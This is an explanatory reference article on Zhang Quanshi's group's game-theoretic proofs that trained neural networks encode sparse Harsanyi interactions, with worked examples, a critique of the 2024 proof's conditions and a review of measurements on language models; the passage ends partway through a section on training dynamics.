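# Zhang Quanshi's proofs that neural networks encode sparse interactions

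## What the proofs are about: a network's output as a sum of interactions

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, often billions of them, and no person writes the rules that lead from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI look for such rules in trained networks. Zhang Quanshi, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who publishes as Quanshi Zhang, leads a group there that uses tools from game theory. The group treats the parts of an input as players in a team and measures how much of the output depends on particular players appearing together.

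Zhang asks whether a short list of symbolic patterns can exactly represent a trained network's inference, meaning how it gets from one input to its output. Each pattern is a specific set of input parts, such as three patches of a dog's face, and a number for how much those parts together add to the output. The list must give the network's output for the full input and for every version with some parts hidden. It must also stay short, even though the number of possible patterns doubles with each additional part.

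Earlier researchers had matched pieces of networks to concepts that people labelled by hand. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, object that this work neither formally defined a concept nor proved that networks contain any. Zhang's group had a definition, but for some years they had only experiments to support it. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warned that the numbers they computed might be just a mathematical transformation of the output, and that a theoretical proof might not exist. Experiments also cover only the networks and inputs already measured, and each measurement takes a lot of computation. A theorem would apply to any network that meets its conditions, whatever its architecture, and would explain why the list of interactions is short. The paper led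 by Qihan Ren gives three such conditions, which limit the size of the patterns and how the output falls as parts of the input are removed.

That paper's title ends in "Sparse Symbolic Concepts in AI Models" in the 2023 arXiv preprint and in "Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs" (DNNs are deep neural networks) in the 2024 version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The later title claims less, because an interaction has an exact definition, while what counts as a concept is partly a question for cognitive science that the authors set aside.

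### Masking, the output and the interaction

The proofs treat an input as a set of n input variables, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Masking an input variable means replacing it with a fixed baseline value that stands for its absence. Li and Zhang used the average over the dataset for tables and photographs, zero (black) for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional point clouds. Each input variable is either kept or masked, so one input yields 2^n masked inputs.

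The proofs are about a network's scalar output v. For classification, the group uses the log odds of the correct class, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. A probability of 0.5 gives v = 0, and a probability of 0.99 gives about 4.6. For a language model, p is the probability of a chosen next word. Let T be a set of input variables, and let u(T) be the output when only the variables in T are kept, minus the output when all variables are masked, so u of the empty set is zero.

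The interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of input variables in S, also called the order of the interaction. For a single input variable the formula gives I({1}) = u({1}). For a pair it gives I({1,2}) = u({1,2}) − u({1}) − u({2}), which is what the two add together beyond what each adds alone. For three, the formula subtracts the pairs from the whole and adds the single variables back, because the pairs have removed them once too often. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity into game theory in 1963, hence the name Harsanyi interaction.

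The group interprets I(S) as the effect of an AND, which enters the output only when every variable in S is present and disappears if any one is masked. For example, in the sentence "he is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together can push a network towards the meaning "beginner", which neither word has alone. Effects can also be negative. Li and Zhang gave the language model OPT-1.3B an unfinished sentence about diabetes and how the body "uses and stores" something, and took "glucoses" as the next word. The word "Diabetes" alone had an effect of 3.10, and the pair "body" and "stores" had an effect of 3.08. The interaction between all three words had an effect of −2.01, so the word and the pair contributed less together than their separate effects suggest.

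### Why the interactions always add up

Add up the interactions of all subsets of S, and the result is exactly u(S). To see this, replace each interaction by its definition and collect the terms that contain u(L), for some fixed subset L of S. Such a term comes from every set T that lies between L and S, and its sign depends on how many variables T has beyond L. If S has d variables more than L, there are "d choose m" ways to add m of them, so the total coefficient of u(L) is

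Σ (d choose m) · (−1)^m, for m from 0 to d, which equals (1 − 1)^d.

This is zero whenever d is at least 1. Only L = S has d = 0, and its coefficient is 1, so only u(S) remains.

The output on any masked input is therefore the fully masked output plus the interactions among the variables still present. Jie Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) also proved, in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, that no other assignment of effects to sets has this property. This is because I({1}) must equal u({1}) and I({2}) must equal u({2}), which together fix I({1,2}), and so on for larger sets. (Jie Ren and Qihan Ren are two different members of Zhang's group.)

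This argument holds for any function, including one that assigns a random number to each masked input. The formula turns 2^n − 1 outputs into 2^n − 1 interactions, from which one can recover the outputs exactly. Recovering them is therefore no evidence about how a network works. Jie Ren and colleagues report that their interactions reproduced the outputs of small networks on masked inputs with a mean squared error of about 10^−9 or less, while the Shapley value, a standard importance score for single variables, left an error of 51 or more. The algebra guarantees that the interactions' error is zero, apart from rounding.

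The algebra does not guarantee a short list of interactions. For the random function, nearly all of the 2^n − 1 interactions would be non-zero, and the list would be as long as the table of outputs it came from. Sparsity means that only a few interactions are large. It is the one part of Zhang's claim that needs conditions, and both proofs are meant to establish it.

### An example with five input variables

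Qihan Ren and colleagues give a small function that makes the definitions easy to check:

v = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃.

There are five input variables, each 0 or 1. In the input considered here, all five equal 1, and masking a variable sets it to 0. Variables 4 and 5 are not in the formula, so they have no influence. The results for the seven non-empty subsets of the other three are as follows.

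| Set S | u(S), output with only S kept | I(S), interaction |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 3 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 5 | 1 |

The last row, for instance, is 5 − (2 + 1 + 3) + (0 + 1 + 1) = 1. Five of the 31 possible interactions are non-zero, one for each term of the formula, and each has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 5, the output on the full input.

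For the same function, the first three variables have Shapley values of 5/6, 7/3 and 11/6. These values split each interaction equally among its variables and also add up to 5, but they don't show which variables interact.

The paper's list of outputs mistakenly gives u({3,4,5}) = 0, although variable 3 alone already contributes 1. If that output were 0, the interactions of {3,4,5}, {1,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,5} and the full set would each change from zero to 1 or −1. The number of non-zero interactions would rise from five to nine, but the interactions would still sum to exactly 5. Changing the output for one set changes the interactions of that set and every larger set containing it, so sparsity is much more fragile than the sum.

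Jie Ren and colleagues also tested the method on functions of this kind, whose true terms are known. They generated 100 of them at random, each with ten variables and between 10 and 100 terms, and the largest interactions matched the true terms every time. This confirms the method on functions built as sums of ANDs, but it doesn't show whether a trained network resembles such a function.

### OR interactions

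Some simple rules look complicated when one may use only ANDs. Suppose a network's output rises by 1 if at least one of several image patches is blue sky. For two patches this OR equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is three AND interactions. For ten patches it becomes 1,023 of them, all of size 1. The group therefore also defines an OR interaction, an effect that appears when at least one variable in a set is present:

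I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T means all input variables except those in T. Exchanging the meanings of "kept" and "masked" turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction, so the mathematics is the same.

Using both kinds at once requires dividing each output into a part for ANDs and a part for ORs, which can be done in many ways. Qihan Ren and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with an even split, then shifts amounts between the two parts until the sum of the absolute values of all interactions is as small as possible. The sparsity in a combined AND-OR count therefore comes partly from this search, not from the network alone.

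### The sparsity that the group observed

Jie Ren and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, made the first of these observations. They covered three sorts of data:

- sentences, with recurrent and convolutional networks that judged sentiment or grammatical acceptability;
- images, with the convolutional networks ResNet and VGG-16 on handwritten digits and faces;
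- tables of census records, bicycle rentals and television news, with small fully connected networks and two methods based on decision trees.

The researchers sorted the interactions by strength and found a few large ones and many close to zero. When they removed weak interactions one at a time, they could usually approximate the output with the 10 to 100 that remained. The models varied in quality, and the two networks for grammatical acceptability were right on only about 65% of sentences, so they are weak evidence for a claim about well-trained networks.

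The same paper shows that the result depends on choices outside the network. Adjusting the baseline values within a narrow range around the average, to make the interactions sparser, reduced the number of strong interactions. Training on deliberately perturbed inputs had a similar effect.

Li and Zhang also studied networks that classified tic-tac-toe boards, wireless signal strengths, handwritten digits, faces with and without eyeglasses, and point clouds of motorbikes. Each network classified more than 97% of examples correctly. They called an interaction salient if its absolute effect exceeded 5% of the largest one on the same input. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, many of which recurred across inputs and across separately trained networks.

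How sparse that is depends on n. Computing every interaction takes 2^n runs of the network, which is infeasible for the 2,500 points of a motorbike or the pixels of a photograph. The researchers therefore marked 8 to 10 meaningful parts by hand in each image or point cloud and treated each part as one input variable. The parts of a face were the forehead, eyes, nose, cheeks, mouth, chin and hair, and those of a motorbike included the seat, light and wheels. Eight parts allow 256 sets and ten allow 1,024. Twenty salient interactions out of 1,024 is 2%, but 80 out of 256 would be nearly a third. The number of interactions above a threshold is also a poor guide to the error from dropping the rest, since several hundred small effects can add up to a large one.

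Another concern is that the interactions may be sparse because people chose the parts by hand. Two checks provide evidence against this. Li and Zhang used an algorithm to divide face images into patches of similar colour, and the interactions of two ResNets stayed sparse. Qihan Ren and colleagues enlarged the parts of handwritten digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and saw no clear change. Both checks used few enough variables to compute all the interactions, so neither shows what happens when n is in the hundreds.

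Later counts are similar. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) found typically no more than about 50 interactions of noticeable strength per input, across several networks and tasks. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), which contains the second proof, found sparse interactions in image networks, large language models and a point-cloud network. It also found that sparsity changed little between models of different sizes.

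## The three conditions and the 2024 proof

The 2024 proof by Qihan Ren and colleagues applies to one trained network and one input at a time. Ren and colleagues assume three properties of the network's outputs on masked inputs and derive from them a limit on the number of salient interactions. They do not model how training produces the network.

Two of the properties concern the average output curve. Its value at m, written ū(m), is the mean of u(T) over all sets T of m input variables. The curve starts at ū(0) = 0, with all variables masked, and ends at ū(n) = u(N), with all variables kept. Condensing 2^n outputs into n + 1 averages keeps the proof short, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel out in an average, so the curve may not show them.

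### The conditions and the reasons for them

The order cap limits the size of the interactions. For some M smaller than n,

I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.

The authors reason that a large AND is fragile, since masking any one of 100 variables would remove an interaction among all of them. They regard such an elaborate pattern as overfitting, which networks do not commonly learn. They add that other researchers studying game-theoretic interactions also ignore very high orders.

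The cap follows from a condition on derivatives. In the Taylor series of the network's output around the fully masked input, each term is a product of powers of the differences xᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the baseline value of variable i. Masking a variable sets its difference to zero and removes every term that contains it, so the terms that contain exactly the variables in a set S together behave like an AND of those variables. Only one assignment of effects to sets reproduces all the outputs, so the sum of these terms must equal I(S). A term with more than M variables involves a derivative of order above M. If all those derivatives are zero, so are all interactions above order M.

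This derivative condition is much stricter than the cap on interactions. A function whose derivatives above order M are zero everywhere is a polynomial of degree at most M. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so they have no high-order derivatives in the ordinary sense. The authors suggest using finite differences instead, but their proof needs only the cap.

Monotonicity means that the average output never falls as more variables are kept:

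ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

A well-trained network should be more confident when less of the input is hidden. The condition applies to the average confidence over all sets with the same number of visible variables, which is much more stable than the change from adding one variable. An added variable may be irrelevant or may count against the correct class.

The power limit restricts how fast the average output may fall under masking. For some constant p > 0,

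ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

Networks often have to classify partly hidden objects, so their confidence should not collapse when some variables are missing. With p = 1, keeping half of the variables preserves at least half of the average output. With p = 2 it preserves at least a quarter, and with p = 10 perhaps only a thousandth. The 2024 proof sets no maximum for p and relies on measurements, which gave about 0.9 to 1.5 on language models.

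The paper lists several functions with dense interactions that violate these conditions. One has random noise in its output on every masked input. The interaction for a set S sums 2^|S| noise terms, so the variance of the noise doubles with each extra variable, which violates the cap on interaction order. Another function's output depends only on whether the number of kept variables is odd or even. All of its interactions are non-zero, and its average output curve zigzags.

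The five-variable example, v = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃, meets all three conditions. No interaction involves more than three variables, so M = 3. The curve appears below, next to the upper bound that the power limit sets when p = 2.

| Variables kept, m | Average output ū(m) | Ceiling m² · ū(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
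| 5 | 5 | 10 |

The paper's appendix gives 1.8 instead of 1.9 because it uses a mistaken output for the set {3,4,5}. The curve rises with either value. Its last step determines p. In that step, m grows by a factor of 1.25 and the output by a factor of 1.5625, which is 1.25², so the smallest p that works is 2.

### From the curve to a count

Let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of order k. An interaction of order k contributes to a masked input only if that input keeps all k of its variables. Among the masked inputs that keep m variables, a share C(m,k)/C(n,k) does so, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The average output is therefore

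ū(m) = Σ C(m,k)/C(n,k) · A(k), for k from 1 to M.

The sum stops at M because of the order cap. In the example, A(1) = 2, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 1. At m = 3 the formula gives (3/5)·2 + (3/10)·2 + (1/10)·1 = 1.9.

The other two conditions put limits on the curve. Monotonicity keeps it at or above ū(0), which is zero. Setting m′ = 1 in the power limit gives a ceiling, so that

0 ≤ ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1).

The proof then has to turn limits on the curve into limits on the totals A(k). The authors divide each total by ū(1) and write the result in base n, as a sum of powers of n. They merge the powers from p (rounded down) upwards into one leading term:

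A(k) = (λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n) · ū(1).

Each λ(k) lies between −1 and 1, and all orders share the same δ, which measures how far the totals exceed n^p. Putting these totals back into the formula for the curve combines the λ(k) into a single coefficient,

λ = Σ C(m₀,k)/C(n,k) · λ(k).

A determinant calculation shows that λ is non-zero for at least one m₀ among n, n − 1, …, n − M. The curve at m₀ cannot exceed n^p · ū(1), so n^(p+δ) cannot exceed roughly n^p/|λ|. This is the paper's Theorem 2, from which the paper concludes that A(k) is of order n^(p+δ). In the example, the totals are 5, 5 and 2.5 times ū(1), well below n^p = 25.

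Theorem 3 goes from totals to counts. Within an order, positive and negative effects may offset each other, which makes A(k) smaller than the sum of the absolute effects. The cancellation ratio η(k) is A(k) divided by that sum. Every salient interaction adds at least τ to the sum, so if R(k) is the number of salient interactions of order k,

τ · R(k) ≤ Σ |I(S)| = |A(k)| / |η(k)|, and hence R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

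All effects in the example are positive, so η(k) = 1 at every order up to three. With τ = 1, the theorem limits the counts at orders one, two and three to 2, 2 and 1, which are the true counts. With the group's usual threshold of 5% of the largest effect, τ is 0.05 and the limits rise to 40, 40 and 20, more than the 5, 10 and 10 sets that exist at those orders. There are about n^k/k! sets of order k, so the bound is informative only when n is large and k is above p + δ.

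The theorem limits the number of salient interactions but not the error from dropping the rest. Ren and colleagues argue informally that this error is small. An interaction is a signed sum of 2^|S| network outputs, and they consider it unrealistic for the terms to nearly cancel without cancelling exactly. They conclude that most interactions below the threshold should be zero.

### Checking the steps

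The checks from here on are this reference's own analysis, except where a source is named.

The order cap alone leaves about n^M/M! possible interactions. With 100 variables and M = 3, that is 166,750 out of 2^100, or roughly 10^30. The other two conditions reduce the count further, from about n^M to about n^(p+δ). When M is close to n, the cap has almost no effect. The comparison of the bound with real counts uses n = 10 and M = 9, so the cap excludes only the set of all ten variables.

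The proof uses monotonicity only to show that the curve is never negative. It therefore also works for a curve that rises and then dips, provided the curve stays at or above zero and meets the power limit.

The conditions are not necessary for sparsity either. Suppose a network's output is the AND of two words, so it has only one interaction. Each word alone gives an output of zero, so ū(1) = 0. Since ū(2) is positive, no value of p satisfies the power limit.

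δ is a more serious problem. Theorem 2 establishes that λ is not zero, but λ may be very close to zero, which allows a large δ. For example, if M = 2, λ(1) = 1 and λ(2) = −1, the two terms cancel exactly at m₀ = n. At m₀ = n − 1, λ is 1/n, which allows δ to be about 1 and raises the bound from n^p to n^(p+1). This happens because the proof uses only the last M + 1 points of the curve, where the contributions of different orders look almost the same. Halfway along the curve, the combination in this example is about 1/4.

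For a fixed M and a growing n, using the whole curve repairs the proof. The curve is a polynomial in m of degree at most M, and its values at the whole numbers from 0 to n are bounded. The cryptography paper *Indistinguishability Lifting for Keyed Oracles, Compressed Ideal Cipher, and More Applications* (2026) describes how to extend such a bound to the points in between. It uses the Markov brothers' inequality, which limits the polynomial's slope between 0 and n to 2M²/n times its largest absolute value there. If n is at least 4M², the slope is at most half that largest absolute value. Every point is within 1/2 of a whole number, so the polynomial's largest absolute value between 0 and n is at most a third greater than its largest absolute value at the whole numbers.

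Now rescale m so that it runs from 0 to 1. For large n, the polynomial's coefficients are close to the totals A(k), and a bounded polynomial of degree M on this interval has bounded coefficients. Hence

|A(k)| ≤ c · n^p · ū(1),

where c depends on M but not on n, and δ no longer matters. Monotonicity would give a stronger result here. A curve that never falls cannot exceed its final value, so |A(k)| ≤ c · u(N), without any p.

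The repair fails when M is close to n. A polynomial of degree M that is bounded at n + 1 equally spaced points can grow between them by a factor that is exponential in M²/n, according to a theorem by Coppersmith and Rivlin cited in *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (2016).

For example, suppose a function's output is an OR of the first nine of its ten variables, with an effect of 1. The function meets the three conditions with M = 9 and p = 0.16, and effects of the same order don't cancel, yet 511 of its 1,023 interactions have size 1. Order 5 alone has 126 of these, which requires a δ of about 2. The group could describe the function with one OR interaction, but the 2024 theorem concerns the number of AND interactions.

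### Cancellation as a fourth condition

Even with δ under control, Theorem 3 gives a useful limit only if η(k) is not too small, which the three conditions do not ensure. For example, suppose each of eight input variables has an effect of 1 on its own. Of the 56 possible triples, 28 have an interaction of +1 and the other 28 have an interaction of −1. All other interactions are zero.

The order cap holds with M = 3. The triples add up to zero, so they cancel in the averages and ū(m) = m. This curve rises steadily and meets the power limit with p = 1. But every triple is as strong as a single variable, so a threshold low enough to make the single variables salient makes all 56 triples salient too. At order 3, A and η are both zero, and Theorem 3 sets no limit.

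The mismatch grows with the number of variables. With 100 variables, there are 161,700 salient triples, whereas p = 1 suggests around 100 salient interactions. With eight variables, raising M to 7 and balancing the signs at every order from 2 to 7 makes 254 of the 255 possible interactions salient, while the average output curve is still ū(m) = m. Without a limit on cancellation, the three conditions do not imply sparsity.

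Ren and colleagues assume in their Case 1 that |η(k)| is far greater than 1/n. In Case 2, where positive and negative effects almost cancel, they acknowledge that the bound becomes much higher but maintain that the count stays far below C(n,k) unless η(k) is exponentially small. This is too optimistic for a fixed order. There are only about n³/6 triples, so if A(3) is about n and τ is 1, an η(3) of 6/n² already makes the bound as large as the number of triples.

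The gap also affects how the theorem can be used. Ren and colleagues write that it guarantees sparsity "without a need of actually computing the interactions". Researchers can estimate the average output curve from a sample of masked inputs, but η(k) depends on the absolute size of the interactions, which they cannot determine from the curve. Anyone who wants to evaluate the bound therefore has to compute interactions. Ren and colleagues nevertheless list only three conditions in the paper's abstract and call them sufficient on their project page.

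### How later papers state the result

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studies how interactions change during training, omits η from the bound. It gives the number of salient AND interactions as O(n^ξ/τ), meaning at most a constant times n^ξ/τ. It describes ξ as a parameter for the smoothness of the network and reports that ξ is usually between 1.9 and 2.2. A footnote and Appendix B set out the conditions (the order cap, monotonicity and the power limit), but neither mentions η or relates ξ to p and δ.

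In this form, the bound does not follow from its conditions. The balanced triples meet every condition with p = 1, but their number grows as n³, so ξ would have to be 3. With balanced signs at every order up to n − 1, the count grows exponentially and no fixed ξ is large enough. If researchers instead choose ξ to match the number of interactions they have counted, ξ only summarises that measurement, and the theorem cannot be used to predict it.

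The training-dynamics paper also extends the result to OR interactions through the usual exchange of "kept" and "masked". The conditions then apply to a different curve, the average loss of output as more variables are masked. A network that loses nothing when any single variable is masked can meet the original power limit but fails the exchanged version for every p, so the conditions need to be checked separately for OR interactions.

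Several papers from 2026 repeat the shorter account. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) says sparsity was proved under "three common conditions", and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) derives it from the same three. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call these conditions sufficient, although their own experiments show that large groups of interactions in real networks can nearly cancel out. When they fine-tuned language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the interactions that fine-tuning removed were mostly of high order, and their positive and negative effects offset each other almost completely. This measurement pools all orders and covers only the removed interactions, so it does not give η(k) for a whole model.

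The second proof, in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, puts η back into the bound. The paper states that it does not derive the distribution of η theoretically, and it relies on measurements instead.

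## How well real networks fit the 2024 proof

The 2024 proof assumes its three conditions rather than deriving them from training, so only measurement can show whether it applies to a given network. Ren and colleagues measured three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, which date from 2022 and 2023 and are small and weak by 2026 standards. The group published its tests on newer models with the second proof.

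### The test on three language models

The texts came from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers took the opening 30 or more words from each of the first 1,000 paragraphs and had the model predict the next meaningful word. Ten meaningful words in each text served as input variables, while all other words stayed visible, so one text required 1,024 runs of the model.

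Even the "fully masked" input therefore kept at least two thirds of its words, which can make interactions look simpler than they are. If three of the ten words act together with two background words, the interaction is measured as order 3, not 5, because the background words are never masked. Low orders among the ten chosen words therefore don't establish low orders in the whole text.

The researchers dropped texts for which the model predicted a word such as "the", and texts in which the ten words raised the output by less than 1 (OPT), 2 (LLaMA) or 3 (Aquila). On the log-odds scale, a rise of 3 multiplies the odds by 20. This filter favours monotonicity, because a text whose ten words lowered the output would break that condition. Percentages such as 89.87% cannot come from exactly 1,000 texts, so the filter must have removed some.

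| Average per text, except the first row | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts where the average output curve rises throughout | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Salient interactions where the curve rises throughout | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Salient interactions where it does not | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |
| Salient interactions of orders 1 to 9, for comparison with the bound | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
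| Upper bound from the theorem | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

The curve rose at every step for about 85 to 90% of the texts. This strongly supports monotonicity on the texts that passed the filter, since a single dip in ten steps counts as a failure. Ren and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete training, arguing that sentences are too diverse for a language model to converge fully. This explanation is hard to test because they don't separately measure how well a model is trained.

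Where the curve dipped, the models had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as where it didn't, but still only 4 to 8% of the 1,024 possible ones. In these results, monotonicity is associated with sparsity but isn't necessary for it. The counts also varied widely between texts. For OPT, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so at least one text must have had more than 80 salient interactions.

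The exponent p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. One visible word out of ten preserves, on average, at least 3% of the ten words' total effect when p = 1.5 and at least 13% when p = 0.9. The models' confidence therefore fell gradually as more words were hidden, which the power limit requires.

### Comparing the counts with the bound

To compare real networks with the theorem, Ren and colleagues set M = 9 and the threshold τ at 5% of the largest effect. The average numbers of salient interactions were far below the bounds. They also trained a five-layer fully connected network on television-news data and, with a threshold of 10%, found 54 salient interactions against a bound of 229.

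With ten variables, M = 9 excludes only the interaction among all ten words, and even that one was probably not always zero. Including order 10 raises the average number of salient interactions per text by 0.33 for OPT, 0.18 for LLaMA and 0.03 for Aquila. If the averages with and without order 10 cover the same texts, as their closeness suggests, the order-10 interaction was salient in about 33%, 18% and 3% of texts, respectively.

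A more serious problem is that the comparison may not test the three conditions at all. The bound divides A(k) by the cancellation ratio η(k), which itself contains A(k). Anyone who inserts measured values for both gets

Σ |I(S)| / τ.

This limit holds for a random function as well as for a trained network. The paper does not say which values went into the bound. If the researchers used measured values, the bound of 198 for OPT means that the absolute effects added up to about ten times the largest one, which is informative about the network but does not depend on the proof.

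The group's later papers give different ranges for the exponent in the bound. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.9 to 1.2, while the group's other 2024 paper on training gives 1.9 to 2.2, though both cite the same theorem. For ten variables, the first range gives a factor of 8 to 16 and the second a factor of 79 to 158.

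The counts also depend on a step that removes supposed noise. An optimisation procedure could shift each of the 1,024 outputs by up to 4% of the ten words' total effect, choosing the shifts that minimised the sum of absolute interactions. These small shifts can add up in a high-order interaction, which is calculated by adding and subtracting many outputs. They can change an order-5 interaction by up to 1.3 times the total effect, and the order-10 interaction by up to 41 times the total effect.

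Ren and colleagues used the same step for the plots in which high-order interactions are close to zero, so those plots are weak evidence for the order cap. The counts support the more modest claim that, for each text, some function that stays within 4% of the network on every masked input has few salient interactions.

### The five exceptions

Ren and colleagues describe five situations in which interactions are not sparse. The first is random noise in the output, which spreads to nearly every interaction. They remove this noise with the procedure above.

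In the second, the output depends only on how many variables are visible. Their example outputs −1 when that number is even and 1 when it is odd. An interaction of order k then has size 2^k, so the one among ten variables reaches 1,024 even though the output never exceeds 1. Other functions of this kind are sparse. For example, if the output equals the number of visible variables, every interaction above order 1 is zero.

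The alternating function also shows how a relative threshold can mislead. The usual threshold is five per cent of 1,024, or about 51, and only the 386 interactions of order 6 and above reach it. A researcher using this threshold would call 637 interactions negligible, although each is at least twice as large as any output.

The third exception is an OR among many variables, as in the earlier blue-sky example. Ren and colleagues suggest treating the OR as a single concept and subtracting it from the output. The remainder should then have sparse AND interactions. This is reasonable, but it changes what the researcher is counting.

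The fourth is a periodic function, and their example is the sine of the sum of the visible inputs. The strength of its interactions depends on how large the inputs are. If each visible variable adds 0.1 to the sum, an interaction of order k is at most 0.1^k, so high-order interactions soon become negligible. If each adds more than π/3, about 1.05, interactions can grow with order.

The last is a task that depends on every input variable at once. Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer network to judge whether the number of ones in a ten-digit binary sequence is odd or even. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. Since 10^9.9 is about 8 billion and there are only 1,023 possible interactions, the theorem sets no useful limit here.

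One objection to draw from this experiment is that nothing in the theory keeps p small. Ren and colleagues reply that they set out to identify the conditions for sparsity, not to promise it in every network, and that a large p should be rare because most classification tasks require some robustness to missing input. This is a fair defence of a conditional theorem, but it is harder to reconcile with their claim in the introduction that the proof makes sparse interactions "a universal phenomenon" across networks and tasks.

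### Noise and the choice of basis

A trained network normally returns the same output for the same input, so "noise" here means small, irregular differences in output between masked inputs, for instance because a gap in a sentence happens to be unusual input for the model. If these irregularities are independent and each has variance σ², the doubling described earlier gives an interaction of order k a variance of 2^k · σ² and a typical error of 2^(k/2) · σ. At order 2 the error is twice that of a single output. At order 10 it is 32 times as large, so an irregularity of 1% of the full output becomes an error of 32%.

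This makes the order cap hard to test. A large high-order interaction may be just accumulated irregularities, and a step that removes noise may also delete a real interaction.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, ran into the same problem when they looked for interactions in texts of up to about 2,000 words. An earlier algorithm from the same group had searched for Harsanyi interactions, which they call Möbius coefficients, but it failed in practice because this basis (a set of simple functions from which all others can be built) amplified the noise. They switched to a Fourier basis, in which each term belongs to a set T of input variables and adds F(T) to the output if the number of visible variables in T is even, or −F(T) if it is odd. F(T) is the average of the outputs over all masked inputs, each taken with the matching sign. Irregularities largely cancel in this average but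 build up in the Harsanyi sum.

The two descriptions contain the same information, and one can convert between them exactly:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

The amplification comes from the factor of 2^|S|, which turns a Fourier term of 0.001 on all ten variables into a Harsanyi interaction of about 1.

Whether a function counts as sparse also depends on the basis. The alternating function from the second exception has a single Fourier term but 1,023 non-zero interactions. An AND of ten variables is one Harsanyi interaction but 1,024 Fourier terms, each of size 1/1,024. The choice of ANDs as the basis therefore needs its own justification.

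Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, using movie reviews. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in output that the Fourier terms reproduce across random masks. An average of 86 terms gave an R² of 0.73 for reviews of roughly 500 to 1,000 words, and 82 terms gave 0.71 for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words. The fit was worse for the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, 36 terms gave an R² of 0.55 for inputs of 512 to 1,023 words.

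This is evidence from outside Zhang's group that a short list of interactions can explain much of the variation, even with roughly 50 to 200 times as many input variables as in the 2024 test. But much of the fit came from single words. The best methods that score each word separately reached 0.61, 0.59 and 0.48 on the same three groups of texts. SPEX also left 27% to 45% of the variation unexplained, and because of the factor 2^|S|, even a small remainder could contain many large Harsanyi interactions.

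The algorithm looks for a short list of terms from the start, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the network has no sparse structure. On the shortest reviews, of 8 to 15 words, it reproduced the outputs almost perfectly but used 370 terms, on average 37% of all possible ones. None of these experiments tested the three conditions of the 2024 proof.

In *ProxySPEX*, a follow-up to SPEX, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to a model's outputs on masked inputs and computed the Fourier terms from the trees. This took about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Keeping only about 200 terms hardly reduced the fit, both for sentiment classification and for matching images with captions.

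They also found that large terms usually come with their subsets. When they removed one variable from the set of a large term, the remaining set also had a large term in more than 80% of cases. If this held without exception, a list of 200 terms could not include any term with eight or more variables, because eight variables have 256 subsets. The figure overstates the pattern somewhat, because removing the only variable from a single-word term leaves the empty set, which counts as a success whenever the constant term is among the largest.

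The pattern is compatible with Zhang's account. An AND of three words has eight Fourier terms of equal size, one for each subset, so a network built from ANDs would show this hierarchy. Other functions, including ORs, would show it too. Butler and colleagues report that their trees do worse on functions that are sparse but not hierarchical, so the method may miss large terms that appear without their subsets.

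### High-order interactions during training

The order cap rests on the idea that networks seldom learn patterns among many variables. Zhang and colleagues' own research on training complicates this. They followed seven networks on six datasets of images, text and point clouds. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. Random outputs would produce the same distribution, because there are more sets of medium size than of any other and the error grows with order. With ten variables and purely random outputs, the total strength is greatest at order 6.

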